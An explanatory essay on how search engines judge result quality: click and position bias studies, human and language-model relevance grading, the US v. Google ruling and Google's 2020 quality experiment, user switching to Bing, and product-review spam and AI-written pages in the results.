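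Users who set their own criteria may still choose badly. Lewandowski, discussing a Goggle for left-wing news, questions whether people should pick news sources that match their politics, since they would then miss the rest of the political spectrum. But a search engine that refused to offer this Goggle would be acting as a Journalist or a Teacher, in Coghlan and colleagues' terms, and its users would again be searching by someone else's criteria.

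Written requests come closest to removing the fixed list, because a person can ask for anything she can describe. But the results then depend on how a model interprets her words. When the cat owner writes "independent", she may mean that the reviewer doesn't sell vacuum cleaners. The model might also exclude reviewers who earn a commission when readers buy through their links, which would remove many of the most thorough tests. To fix this, she would need to see how the engine had interpreted the word and be able to correct it.

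## Do clicks and ratings show what searchers wanted?

The cat owner would have little need to explain what she means by "independent" if a search engine could learn it from clicks and raters' grades. Defenders of behavioural data think it largely can, while critics of relevance think these signals miss much of what she wants. Researchers can test this by comparing searchers' behaviour with what they say they wanted, or with whether they found it. Few experiments do this directly. Many compare clicks with the opinions of judges who were not searching for anything, which tests one proxy for what searchers wanted against another.

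### Why the top result gets the clicks

People click most on the first result, which is often the best, so clicks alone don't show a bias toward its position. To separate the effects of position and quality, researchers have to change the order without telling searchers. Joachims, Granka and colleagues did this with Cornell University students in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005). The students used Google to answer ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is, while a camera tracked their eyes.

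In the first phase, 34 students saw Google's results in their original order. In the second phase, the researchers divided 22 students into three groups. One group saw the normal order, another saw the top two results swapped, and the third saw the whole page in reverse order. None of the students suspected that results had been rearranged. The camera produced usable recordings for only 29 students in the first phase and 16 in the second.

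Students looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked on the first far more often. Judges who had not done the searches then compared the results' titles and extracts. The table covers the second-phase searches in which a student clicked on exactly one of the top two results and the judges preferred one of the two.

| Order shown | Judges preferred | Clicked on first | Clicked on second |
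|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First | 19 | 1 |
| Normal | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
| Swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |

When the judges preferred the first result to the second, students clicked the first 34 times and the second twice. When the judges preferred the second, students still clicked the first more often, by 15 clicks to 9. Joachims and colleagues call this trust bias, because students seemed to rely on Google to put the best result first. But quality also affected their choices. When the results appeared in reverse order, the average position of a clicked result moved down from 2.66 to 4.03.

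*In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) also reported whether students succeeded. Those given worse rankings examined them more closely but still succeeded less often, so their trust in Google hurt their performance. The study probably isn't independent confirmation, because it used the same three result orders as the 2005 paper and all five of that paper's authors worked on it.

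*Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?* (Keane, O'Brien and Smyth, 2008) provides better evidence that a result's position affects whether people click on it. Thirty science students in Dublin used an imitation of Google that showed some lists of results in reverse order. Google's top-ranked result received 70% of first clicks when it was at the top of the page and 10% when it was at the bottom. The tenth-ranked result received 2% at the bottom and 41% at the top. Another 14 students, who were shown the results in random order and asked to rank them, largely agreed with Google's ranking of the best results, so the people who clicked on the top of a reversed list had not found better pages that Google had ranked too low.

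Later evidence suggests that people rely on position less than these experiments implied. In *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated Pan's experiment with 25 students in Germany in April 2016. Google's top-ranked result received about 80% of first clicks when shown first, 55% when shown second and 50% when shown tenth. Position had more influence than relevance on where students looked, but relevance had much more influence on where they clicked.

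Most of these students were studying library science or a similar subject, so they may have been unusually careful. They also rated the results themselves, whereas Pan and colleagues used five outside judges. Some of the apparent bias in the older study may therefore have come from judges misreading what its students wanted. But the German students rated the results after each search, so they may have rated a result more highly because they had already chosen it.

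An AI answer now often appears at the top of the page. In late 2025, Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye Tracking Study*, showed 36 people in Melbourne imitation Google pages with an AI answer above ten links. People spent 59% of their time viewing the results on the answer and 9% on the first link. In an earlier study of pages with only links, the first link had received 31%, though the two studies differed in other ways. People still clicked less often on links further down the list.

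### Correcting for position

An engine that counts clicks without allowing for position can reinforce its own mistakes. Keane and his colleagues warn that a page placed first will attract clicks because it is first, and those clicks will then keep it there. The usual correction gives more weight to clicks on results that people were less likely to see. It rests on a simple model:

chance of a click = chance of seeing the result × chance of clicking on it once seen

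Suppose 1,000 people search for a quiet vacuum cleaner. They all see review A in first place, and 200 click on it. Only 20%, or 200 people, see review B in fifth place, and 60 click on it. A gets more clicks, but 30% of the people who see B click on it, compared with 20% for A. Dividing each review's clicks by its chance of being seen corrects for this difference in visibility, giving 200 / 1 = 200 for A and 60 / 0.2 = 300 for B.

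Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, proved that this weighting removes position bias on average, provided the estimated chances of people seeing each result are right and people have some chance of seeing every relevant result. In their simulations, a system that ignored the bias hardly improved however many clicks it learned from. More data reduces random error but not consistent bias, so correcting the bias may matter more than collecting more clicks.

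They also tried the correction on a working search engine for scientific articles. For a week, they swapped the top result with one chosen at random from the first 21 to estimate how often people saw each position. If a result gets a third as many clicks in fifth place as in first, people presumably see fifth place about a third as often. The researchers then trained one ranking on corrected clicks and another on raw clicks, and merged the two into a single list for each query. People clicked more on the corrected ranking's results for 95 queries, more on the other's for 60, and equally on both for 102.

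The weights vary a good deal between systems. On the scientific search engine, the least visible positions had about a 12% chance of being seen, so a click there counted about eight times as much as a click at the top. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) describes a system in which a click in tenth place counts only 2.51 times as much as one at the top.

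Bias in web search clicks has proved harder to correct. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, tested the standard corrections on records from Baidu, a Chinese search engine. The corrections reliably improved predictions of what people would click on, but did not consistently improve rankings as graded by experts. The corrections may have been inadequate, or the experts may have valued different things from the searchers. We can't tell which from this test, because it had no record of what the searchers wanted.

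The simple model assumes people judge a result the same way wherever it appears, which is likely a weakness. The Cornell students saw the top two results about equally often and still favoured the first. Glick and Seabright found that a high rank attracts clicks partly by getting people's attention, but mainly because people rely on the search engine's reputation in place of the website's own. A correction based only on what people see doesn't remove the effect of that trust from the data. Swapping results can capture some of this effect, because the swaps measure clicks rather than glances.

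Another approach infers less from each click. If the cat owner skips the first two results and clicks on the third, she probably thought the third looked better than those two. In the first phase at Cornell, such inferences matched the judges' preferences 81% of the time, while two judges agreed with each other 90% of the time. This is strong evidence that clicks contain information about relevance. But the method produces a preference only when somebody skips a higher result, so it can suggest moving pages up but can never confirm that the top result belongs there. The 81% also measures agreement with judges, who may not have wanted what the students wanted.

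### Missing clicks and long visits

In the Baidu sample that Hager and colleagues analysed, only 46.6% of search sessions included a click. Some of the other searchers presumably saw nothing worth opening, while others read what they needed on the results page and left, which researchers call good abandonment. For example, a student looking for the tallest mountain in New York has no reason to open a page if the extract under its link names the mountain.

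A fall in clicks can mean that results got worse or that they got better. On reversed pages at Cornell, clicks per query fell from 0.80 to 0.64, and the drop accompanied worse results. But suppose 100 people want to know how loud a vacuum cleaner model is, and 60 of them leave without clicking. The engine then adds the noise level to the extract, and 80 leave without clicking. If the extra 20 read the figure and were happy with it, the change was an improvement, but it would look like a loss to anyone counting clicks.

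Rephrasing a query suggests that the first search failed, but when a person stops searching, the search log doesn't show whether they found an answer or gave up. Weighting clicks by visibility doesn't solve this problem, because the method still uses only the results that people opened. A page gets no credit when its extract on the results page answers the question without a click.

Long visits are also ambiguous, since a useful comparison and a padded review can both keep the cat owner reading. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007) reviews early studies of reading time, which reached conflicting results. Morita and Shinoda found in 1994 that people spent longer on news stories that interested them, and Claypool and colleagues found in 2001 that reading time could predict relevance in web browsing. But Kelly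 and Belkin found in a 2004 study of search tasks that reading time did not indicate relevance, because it varied so much between people and tasks.

There is similar evidence about time spent on the results page itself. In the German experiment, students looked at a reversed page for an average of 37.6 seconds and a normal one for 16.5 seconds. Allawati and colleagues compared each person's behaviour across ten tasks and found that people tended to rate the results as less relevant when they spent longer looking at the links (a correlation of −0.33). They may have looked longer because they were struggling to find something useful. An engine that treated all attention as approval would misinterpret this time, as it would time spent on the pages people opened.

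### Satisfaction and success

Researchers can get closer to searchers' own views by asking them whether they were satisfied. In a 2005 study that the same review describes, Fox and colleagues compared searchers' answers with their behaviour. The length of a session and the number of results pages requested gave some indication of whether the searcher was satisfied with the whole session. A combination of signals, including reading time and how the searcher left the results page, predicted well whether an individual result was relevant. This supports the engineers' view that behaviour is informative if they combine several signals, as Google does.

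Ratings have biases too. In a laboratory experiment, Jansen, Zhang and Schultz (2008) showed people identical results under the names of four search engines. Average relevance ratings differed by 25% between the best-rated and worst-rated brands. An engine with a good reputation could therefore receive better ratings than a rival without giving better results.

Ratings can also be high because of how researchers set up a test. Participants in Melbourne rated the results' relevance 4.2 out of 5 on average. But the researchers had supplied both the goal and the query, so no participant could leave an important wish out of the query the way the cat owner did.

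A satisfied searcher may also have failed at what she set out to do. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (*Nature*, 2024), Aslett and colleagues tested whether searching helped people judge if recent news articles were true, using professional fact-checkers' verdicts as the standard. They showed people both true and false articles and encouraged some participants to search online before deciding which to believe. In five experiments, searching made people more likely to believe the false articles, raising the probability by 19% in one of them.

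To find out why, Aslett and colleagues used a browser extension to record the results that some participants received. The effect was concentrated among people whose search engine returned low-quality sources. A new false story may have few reliable pages about it, and someone who searches for its headline is likely to find sites that repeat the story and closely match the query. The researchers did not measure satisfaction, but a person who finds several sites confirming a story has little reason to feel dissatisfied or to search again. The engine would then record signs of success for a search that left the person worse informed.

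The experiments used recent, deliberately difficult news, so they don't show that searching usually misleads people. The cat owner could still have a similar problem if several sites repeat a manufacturer's claim that its machine is quiet.

In *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to on Google Search* (*Nature*, 2023), Robertson and colleagues used a browser extension to record the results Google showed participants and the sites they visited during the American elections of 2018 and 2020. The news participants chose to visit was more partisan, in line with their own politics, and came from unreliable sources more often than the news in their search results.

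These people's behaviour therefore contained information about their preferences, and Google was not simply pushing them towards partisan news. But the finding also suggests that an engine that followed their choices more closely would show more unreliable news. Whether this would give people what they want depends on whether they would endorse their choices on reflection, which records of visits don't show.

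### Human raters and language models

Raters avoid some of these problems, since they can check facts and judge a page that nobody has clicked on. But Joachims and colleagues point out in their 2016 paper that raters have to guess the searcher's goal, which the person clicking already knows. Better guesses would not fully solve this, since Teevan's participants disagreed even when their goals sounded the same.

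Researchers increasingly use language models for this grading because they are much cheaper than human assessors. Farzi reported in 2025 that models given a single instruction regularly rank competing search systems in nearly the same order as human assessors do, with a Kendall's tau above 0.9. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so without ties, a tau of 0.9 means the rankings agree on 95% of pairs.

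Agreement on individual pages is much weaker. Farzi gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.40, a measure that allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a model and a person each call half of the pages relevant, they will agree on 50% of the pages by chance. A kappa of 0.40 then means they agree on 70%.

Both results can be true because a comparison of search systems averages grades over many pages. If a model grades some pages too high and others too low, the errors largely cancel out unless they favour one system. For example, a model that overrates pages full of the query's words would give an unfair advantage to a ranking that puts those pages at the top. In research that Farzi cites, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues found that combining model grades with an incomplete set of human grades distorted the order of systems in conversational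 search.

The way researchers ask for a grade also matters. Farzi cites a comparison by Arabzadeh and Clarke in which models agreed best with people when asked to choose the better of two passages, but grading each passage separately worked better for ranking whole systems. A company comparing versions of its engine may therefore need a different test from one deciding which review suits a particular reader.

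All these figures compare models with human assessors, not with the people who searched. A model that matched the assessors perfectly would also reproduce their misunderstandings. A model could instead grade pages for thousands of people, using a written description of each person's goal, but researchers would still have to ask those people whether the grades were right.

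## Does a search engine lose by making its results worse?

Clicks and raters' grades can both miss what a searcher wanted, but people can also respond to poor results by searching less or going elsewhere. If enough of them do, the engine loses money and has a reason to improve, even if nobody there understands what the results lacked. Many engineers count on this, and Bing's main criterion for judging experiments, sessions per user, is based on the same assumption. If people stay anyway, critics of advertising have the stronger case, because an engine could give up some quality for extra revenue without losing users.

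### The monopoly ruling and the 2020 study

Much of the debate is about an experiment that became public through *United States v. Google*, the antitrust case the Justice Department filed in October 2020. In August 2024 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google was a monopolist and had broken the law to remain one. The case was about how Google reaches its users, not how it ranks pages. In 2021 Google paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile networks more than $26 billion to make it the default search engine on their products. That was nearly four times its other search-specific costs combined.

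To show that a company has monopoly power, lawyers can point to its ability to raise prices without losing customers. Searching is free, so the judge instead considered Google's ability to let quality fall without losing users. In a 2020 test lasting about three months, Google deliberately weakened some large components of its ranking, such as Navboost and the system that handles synonyms. This lowered the information satisfaction score by one point, twice the drop from losing all of Wikipedia. Global search revenue fell by between 0.66% and 0.99%.

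The judge concluded in the findings of fact that a significant drop in quality would not significantly reduce revenue, but went further in the legal discussion, writing that Google "would not lose search revenue". The study's figures contradict the stronger claim. A loss of 0.66% to 0.99% of Google's 2021 advertising revenue, which was over $146 billion, would be about $1.0 billion to $1.4 billion a year.

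The revenue figure may hide a larger fall in searching, because worse results can raise the revenue from each search, as they did during Bing's bug. In a hypothetical case where searches fell by 2% and revenue per search rose by 1.2%, total revenue would fall by only 0.8% (0.98 × 1.012 ≈ 0.992). Still, Google's revenue fell within three months, whereas Bing's had risen, so weakening the ranking lost Google money even in the short term.

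The judge relied on both the study and Google's admission that, when it changes its search product, it does not consider whether users will go to specific rivals. He reasoned that only a monopolist could ignore that. But the ruling also describes Google reacting to Bing. In 2017 Google found that Bing's first result arrived sooner 98% of the time, by about 300 milliseconds, and it sped up its own pages through an effort called Project Folly.

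The judge based his finding of monopoly mainly on Google's share of searches, which had been above 80% since at least 2009, and on the obstacles facing new competitors. He called the direct evidence limited. Someone can therefore reject his reading of the 2020 study and still accept the ruling.

### A ranking engineer's reply

Ryan Moulton, who had worked on Google's ranking for more than 18 years, set up the experiments. In May 2025 he objected to the court's interpretation of them in posts that Search Engine Roundtable collected. He wrote that people attempt fewer tasks when results are worse and more when they are better, and he thought the judge had mistaken big numbers for small ones. He also thought it perverse to use experiments that Google runs because it wants to improve search to argue that it has no incentive to improve.

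Moulton made a statistical point as well. Analysts had compared changes in the quality score with changes in how much people used Google, and both measures are noisy. When someone fits a line through many such comparisons, random error in the quality score makes the line too flat:

estimated effect = true effect × (real variation in quality / all variation in the score)

Suppose a real one-point decline reduces searching by 1.5%, but a third of the variation in the score is measurement error. The analysts would then estimate an effect of 1.5% × 2/3 = 1%. The correction matters less for a single experiment that lowers quality by a large, well-measured amount, which is how the court describes the 2020 study. How far the correction applies depends on details that Google hasn't published.

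The public record supports Moulton on the direction of the effect. Pandu Nayak testified that Google ran the study to find out whether better results lead people to search more, and that they do, even when people aren't told that anything has changed. But Google did not make the size of the effect public. Outsiders can see the revenue figure, which Moulton says he never saw, but not the usage figures he calls big. He posted a slide that he said showed enormous growth from ranking improvements, but a team's slide about its own successes is weaker evidence than the full results.

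Nayak added that the relationship might not stay linear, so a much larger decline could drive away far more people than the 2020 figures imply. Multiplying the result by ten therefore wouldn't reliably predict how many people a ten-point decline would drive away.

The same court later took a view closer to Moulton's. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* quotes the remedies ruling as saying that improving quality raises revenue, because "superior search results attract additional users". That is hard to reconcile with the claim that Google would lose nothing by making its results worse.

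### Who sees the money

Moulton never learned how his experiments affected advertising revenue because Google keeps such figures from the people who work on ranking. This prevents them from favouring a change for the revenue it brings in. He wrote that the founders of this policy understood that changing the ranking to influence revenue would hurt the product and, in the long run, the company.

Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Team Launched Changes That Negatively Impacted Revenue Substantially* (2021) reports an earlier comment by Moulton that he and his colleagues had launched ranking changes that substantially reduced revenue. If so, Google was at least sometimes willing to accept lower revenue for better results. Moulton must also have heard about the losses from someone, so the separation between ranking and revenue can't be complete.

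The separation between search and advertising is weaker still among executives. In the 2019 emails that the Justice Department (2023) published, Anil Sabharwal of the Chrome team had to ask the advertising division for "the actual revenue numbers", but the heads of search already knew that revenue was behind plan. Even when engineers don't see the figures, the people above them can still set targets or move staff to projects that earn more.

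A search engine's revenue can also stay the same when worse results lead people to use it less. Liu (2025), in *EU 2025 Report on the value of news content*, describes a Google experiment on 1% of users in eight EU countries. For two and a half months, Google removed results from press publications covered, or possibly covered, by a European copyright rule. The number of daily users fell by 0.8%, but search advertising revenue did not change. Liu attributes this to people using Google less for news but still coming for commercial searches.

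Google had an interest in this result, since publishers can use the rule to seek payment for their articles, and a finding that news earns Google nothing weakens their position. The result is still plausible, because few advertisers compete to appear beside news. It suggests that the risk of losing revenue protects users much better in some searches than in others. If the cat owner leaves while shopping for a vacuum cleaner, Google loses a valuable customer. If she leaves because she can't find local news, it may lose almost nothing. But Google also gains most from diverting her to an advert when she is shopping.

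### Learning to ignore adverts

People who keep using a search engine can still reduce its revenue by ignoring its adverts. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang call this "ads blindness" in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015). They use "sightedness" for the opposite, when good adverts make people more willing to click. All three worked in Google's search advertising group and wanted to know whether a change that raised revenue today would lower it later.

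An ordinary experiment can't easily show whether a search engine loses by making its results worse. If one group sees more adverts than another for three months, the difference in clicks combines the immediate effect of the extra adverts with the effect of whatever people have learned from them. Hohnhold and his colleagues separated the two by showing both groups the same adverts after the test. Any remaining difference had to come from what people had seen before.

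To track the learning as it happened, the researchers added another group and chose new members for it every day. These people saw the new version on their one day in the group and the old version otherwise. The researchers compared them with people who had been seeing the new version for weeks. Both groups saw the same kind of page and differed only in what they had seen before.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that extra adverts raise revenue by 3% at once. After three months, people who have seen the extra adverts click 5% less often than others when both see the same page. If the company keeps the extra adverts, its revenue will be about 1.03 × 0.95 = 0.98 of what it was at the start, a loss of 2%.

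After each of ten changes to Google's advert system, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. The direction depended on the quality of the adverts they had seen or clicked on. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, measured that quality by how relevant an advert was and how good a page it led to. In 2011 Google changed the auction that decides which adverts appear to take account of these long-term effects. Google also cut the number of adverts on phones by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for users and for business. They call the idea that "more ads equals more money" misguided in the long view.

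This is good evidence against the simplest form of the advertising critique. Even a company without a serious rival can lose money by showing people bad adverts, because it can't make them click. But the experiments measured clicks on adverts, not the quality of organic results. A person who learns to distrust organic results doesn't reduce Google's income in the same way, and may even rely more on the adverts. The 2019 emails show that the argument continued inside Google after the studies.

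### Paying Google users to try Bing

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) studied why people stay with Google by paying some users to switch away from it. In spring 2024, the researchers recruited American desktop users from a survey platform and recorded their searches with a browser extension. The final sample had 1,461 people, about 96% of whom used Google.

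The researchers asked one group of Google users to choose Google or Bing as their default search engine and showed them how to set it, with no reward for either choice. They offered a second group money to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose again. They offered a third group $10 to use Bing for two days, then did not intervene again. The table gives Bing's share of each group's searches, including searches by people who turned the offer down.

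| Group of Google users | During the paid period | Later in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a default, no payment | none | 2.5% |
| Offered $1, $10 or $25 for two weeks, then chose again | 60% | 22% |
| Offered $10 for two days, then left alone | 73% | 40% |

Most Google users seem to prefer Google. Only 1.2% of the first group chose to switch when the researchers made it easy, and even an offer of $25 raised Bing's share to only 74%. But many preferences were weak, since offering $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised its share to 31%.

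Some people also preferred their search engine because they didn't know the alternative. Of those who took $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 33% chose to keep it when the payment ended. In a follow-up survey of people who had kept Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it. People can't easily tell when their search engine has become worse than a rival they have never tried.

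Inertia explains much of the gap between the last two rows. People who had used Bing for only two days were more likely to be using it weeks later than people who had used it for two weeks, because nobody had prompted the two-day group to choose again. In the survey, 42% of those who stayed with Bing said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort, while 38% said they wanted to keep using it.

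From these results Allcott and colleagues estimated that 34% of users never reconsider their search engine. This limits how much an engine can lose by getting worse:

share who leave = (1 − 0.34) × share who would prefer the rival if they thought about it

If worse results made 10% of users prefer the rival, only 6.6% would switch. The formula behind this figure assumes that users know how good the rival is. Many Google users underestimate Bing, so even fewer would probably switch.

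Their model also estimates how much of Google's lead depends on such obstacles. If everyone paid attention, could switch effortlessly and knew how good both engines were, Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24%, still far behind Google's. If Bing instead became the default on every browser, its share would rise by 39 percentage points, but the average user would be worse off by the equivalent of $73 a year, because many people would keep using an engine they liked much less. So Google's users do prefer it on the whole, but their loyalty is not good evidence that it serves them as well as it could.

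The researchers also tested worse results themselves. They offered Google users $10 to try Bing for two weeks, and for half of them the extension reversed the order of Bing's organic results on each page. The reversal led those who accepted to rate Bing lower. The share of searches in which they clicked on the top organic link fell by 15 percentage points from a base of 24%. Clicks on adverts rose by 1.9 points from a base of 1.7%. Bing's bug had been profitable because it diverted clicks to adverts in the same way.

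These people were also less likely to keep using Bing, but the difference was only 3.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.9. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of 2, so the test doesn't show whether worse results drive people away. It may also understate how people would react to a decline at Google. Google users had expected Bing's links to be almost as bad as the reversed lists made them, and people are less likely to be disappointed by a product they already thought was poor.

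Desktop users who take surveys for money may be unusually willing to switch for $10, and changing the default may be harder on a phone. Several of the researchers had worked at Microsoft, and one had consulted for Google in litigation. They found both a real preference for Google and an advantage it gets from people's inattention, so the results don't clearly favour either company.

### Could fall, was lowered, has fallen

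The 2020 study alone does not show that Google ruined its search engine for money. That conclusion needs separate evidence for each of three claims: that search quality could fall without much loss to Google, that it did fall, and that Google lowered it on purpose.

The experiments support a modest version of the claim that a search engine can lower quality without losing much revenue. A one-point decline in quality reduced Google's search revenue by less than 1% over three months. A company would still lose money by making its results worse unless the change also brought in enough revenue to offset that loss. If a change made results one point worse but would otherwise raise revenue by 3%, the company would come out about 2% ahead, at least until more users left.

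In 2020, Google deliberately lowered its search quality as a temporary test. To show that it lowered quality for profit, critics would need evidence that it decided to do so, and the 2019 emails contain none. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia concluded that Google's agreements had let it degrade the quality of its text adverts, but this finding did not cover organic results. The court credited Google with consistent innovation in search and the highest search quality in the industry.

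The court also found that the agreements had reduced the incentive to invest and innovate. This suggests that a company with little to fear from competitors might leave faults unfixed, or improve more slowly than it would under pressure, without anyone making results worse. The cat owner would still be harmed, but she couldn't detect it by comparing this year's results with last year's, because the improvements were never made.

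Results can also get worse for reasons the search engine didn't cause. Moulton thinks people expect more than they used to, and that the web has declined because the market for writing content has "basically disappeared". If he is right, Google could improve its ranking every year and still have fewer good vacuum cleaner reviews to show.

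## Have search results got worse?

Many people on social media complain that search engines find less and less genuine content, and that product searches in particular return mostly junk. Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) set out to test this complaint in *Is Google Getting Worse?* They wrote that the evidence until then had been anecdotal.

Anecdotes can't settle the question because, as Moulton argued, the web and people's expectations change along with the ranking. Memory is also unreliable. The cat owner may remember an excellent vacuum cleaner review she found in 2012 but have forgotten how bad the other results were.

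People's queries change too, so an engine's overall success rate can fall even if it gets better at both easy and hard queries. Suppose an engine gives a good result for 95% of easy queries and 60% of hard ones. If a fifth of queries are hard, it succeeds 88% of the time. Ten years later it manages 96% and 65%, but people have learned to try harder queries, which now make up half of the total. Its success rate has dropped to 80.5%.

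To separate these causes, researchers would need old results pages, copies of the pages they linked to, and the opinions of the people who searched, but they rarely have any of these. *The enshittification of online search?* (2025) notes that much of the academic work compared engines on fewer than 100 queries, and that researchers lack robust, affordable ways to follow quality over time. Collecting new data has also become harder. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites trade-press reports that since September 2026 Google has sent altered results to suspected rank trackers, services that record where pages appear in search results. By one account, Google alters 5% to 20% of the results pages these services collect, depending on the tracker.

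### How a signal loses its value

Search engine optimisation is often harmless. A clear page title, for example, helps both the engine and the searcher. Optimisation becomes a problem when a signal is easier to produce than the quality it stands for. Economists know this as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Bevendorff and colleagues cite Zobel's argument that research on search engines is prone to the same problem, because researchers can't easily quantify users' satisfaction, so they measure relevance instead.

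A site's reputation is a good example. Google generally presumes that a page is about as good as the rest of its site, according to a help document quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Won't Enforce Its Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions In Europe* (2026). This is a sensible guess about a new page that nobody has clicked on yet. If 900 of the 1,000 product pages on respected sites are good, but only half of those on unknown sites are, favouring the respected sites helps searchers a great deal.

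It also makes space on those sites valuable. A payday lender that could never rank well by itself can pay a newspaper to host its pages, a practice called parasite SEO. If companies rent space for 800 pages and only 160 are good, the share of good pages on respected sites drops from 90% to 1,060 / 1,800, or 59%. That is little better than the 50% for unknown sites, so a site's reputation is now a weak signal of a page's quality, even though the newspapers' own pages have not got worse.

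Google announced a policy against this in March 2024 and began demoting the rented sections in May, after manual reviews, according to a history of the policy by PPC Land (2026). Google tightened the wording in November. *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) said that pages meant to exploit a site's ranking break the policy even if the publisher was involved in producing them. Google also described systems that treat a section as a separate site if it is very different from the rest. In the example, this restores the signal, because the engine would estimate that 90% of the newspapers' own pages are good and 20% of the rented ones are.

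A spammer can also acquire an entire site. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026), a study of websites written mostly by language models, found CGS.org among Bing's results in 2025. The address had once belonged to a nonprofit, the Center for Governmental Studies, but by then hosted generic articles on subjects from weather to tattoos. Google had announced a rule against abusing expired addresses on the same day as its policy on rented pages.

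### A year of product reviews

Bevendorff and colleagues followed this contest using 7,392 queries, each made by putting "best" in front of a product category, from headphones to anvils. They collected the top 20 organic results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results, in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. Google made eleven substantial updates to its ranking in that time.

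For each of 6.6 million results, they measured features such as the length, repetitiveness and readability of the text and the use of headings. They also counted affiliate links, which pay the site owner a commission when readers click through to a shop or buy something. For comparison, they ran the queries on ChatNoir, a research engine that ranks a fixed collection of pages by a basic word-matching formula. They classified the most frequent sites by hand. "Review farms" in the table are sites that mass-produce low-effort product lists, while spam sites have no real editorial content.

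| | Google (via Startpage) | Bing | DuckDuckGo | ChatNoir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results with affiliate links | 29% | 42% | 41% | 18% |
| Spam, share of frequent sites | 9% | 23% | 31% | 3% |
| Review farms, share of frequent sites | 16% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Authentic review sites, share of frequent sites | 2% | 3% | 5% | 0% |

ChatNoir, a simple engine, returned less spam than the commercial ones, presumably because spammers don't bother to optimise for it. It also returned fewer reviews of any kind (39% of its results, compared with 54% for Google), which explains part of the difference in affiliate links. Half of the sites it returned most often were shops, so the cat owner is unlikely to have preferred it.

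On the commercial engines, pages nearer the top had more affiliate links and longer, more repetitive text. Bevendorff and colleagues found an almost perfect correlation between position and affiliate links (−0.99), but only because they averaged a huge number of pages at each of the 20 positions. Affiliate links could not predict where an individual page would rank.

Google's updates worked temporarily. Spam sites often disappeared from its results within two weeks of an update, and the number of affiliate links on the most link-heavy pages fell after September 2022 and again after updates in February and April 2023. Between updates, affiliate pages slowly recovered. Bing started out worse but improved more, cutting its number of these links by almost 70% between February and August 2023. The text of the pages returned became more repetitive on all the engines.

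Bevendorff and colleagues found that Google's results had improved somewhat on affiliate spam by the end of their study, though critics might cite the study as proof of Google's decline. They think the most likely pattern is a constant struggle in which spam repeatedly enters and leaves the results. They had no results from before 2022, so they couldn't test whether Google was better in 2012.

Their measures are also proxies, because they had no reports from searchers on whether a page had helped. An affiliate link creates a conflict of interest, but Wirecutter, which they classify as an authentic review site, earns commissions too. Repetition is ambiguous because longer texts repeat more words, and a fair comparison of twelve vacuum cleaners may have to mention suction for each one. Queries that start with "best" are also among the most attractive targets for affiliate marketers, so the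 results are weak evidence about searches for a train timetable or the symptoms of anaemia.

*Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) used a much larger set of queries, repeatedly collecting Google's results for more than a million, and found small improvements in the average quality of the sites. Three core updates and two spam updates during the study had little effect on that average. But the average can hide problems in a small group of queries. Google had put a warning about low-quality results on 375 of the queries, and many of these still returned low-quality sites after the warning was gone.

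### AI-written pages in the results

Language models have made it much easier to imitate a useful page. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, compared with almost none before 2022. The estimate comes from running detection software on 5.1 million pages and correcting for its errors. The share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since early 2025. The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026) reports a much lower estimate for July, but the Pew Research Center counted only the pages its detector flagged, without correcting for those it missed.

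An engine that favours well-linked sites shows its users less AI text. Visokay and colleagues grouped sites by PageRank and found AI text on 27.5% of pages in the group with the lowest PageRank and 11.6% in the group with the highest.

For Google's results, most of the figures come from companies in the SEO business. Graphite, one such firm, classified 14% of the articles it found in Google's results in 2025 as AI-generated, meaning that AI had written at least half of the text. In its tests the detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles and missed 0.6% of AI articles, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). A standard correction uses these error rates:

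true share = (0.14 − 0.042) / (1 − 0.042 − 0.006) ≈ 0.10

The true share may therefore have been nearer 10%, if the detector did as well on real pages as in the test. It probably missed more AI-written pages than it did in the test, because Graphite generated its test articles with only one model, GPT-4o. Graphite's figure for 2024 was 12%, but it used a different detector that year, so the two figures don't establish a rise.

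Ahrefs, which sells SEO tools, examined about 150,000 pages from Google's top ten results in June 2026. On average, its detector classified 27% of the text on first-place pages as AI-generated, compared with 31% on tenth-place pages, according to Search Engine Journal. Google had also indexed 49% of the pages with the least AI text and 40% of those with the most. Ahrefs' interpretation is the title of its report, *Google Doesn’t Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content (331k Pages Studied)* (Law, 2026). The small differences fit that interpretation, but they would also appear if AI text were more common on new and obscure sites.

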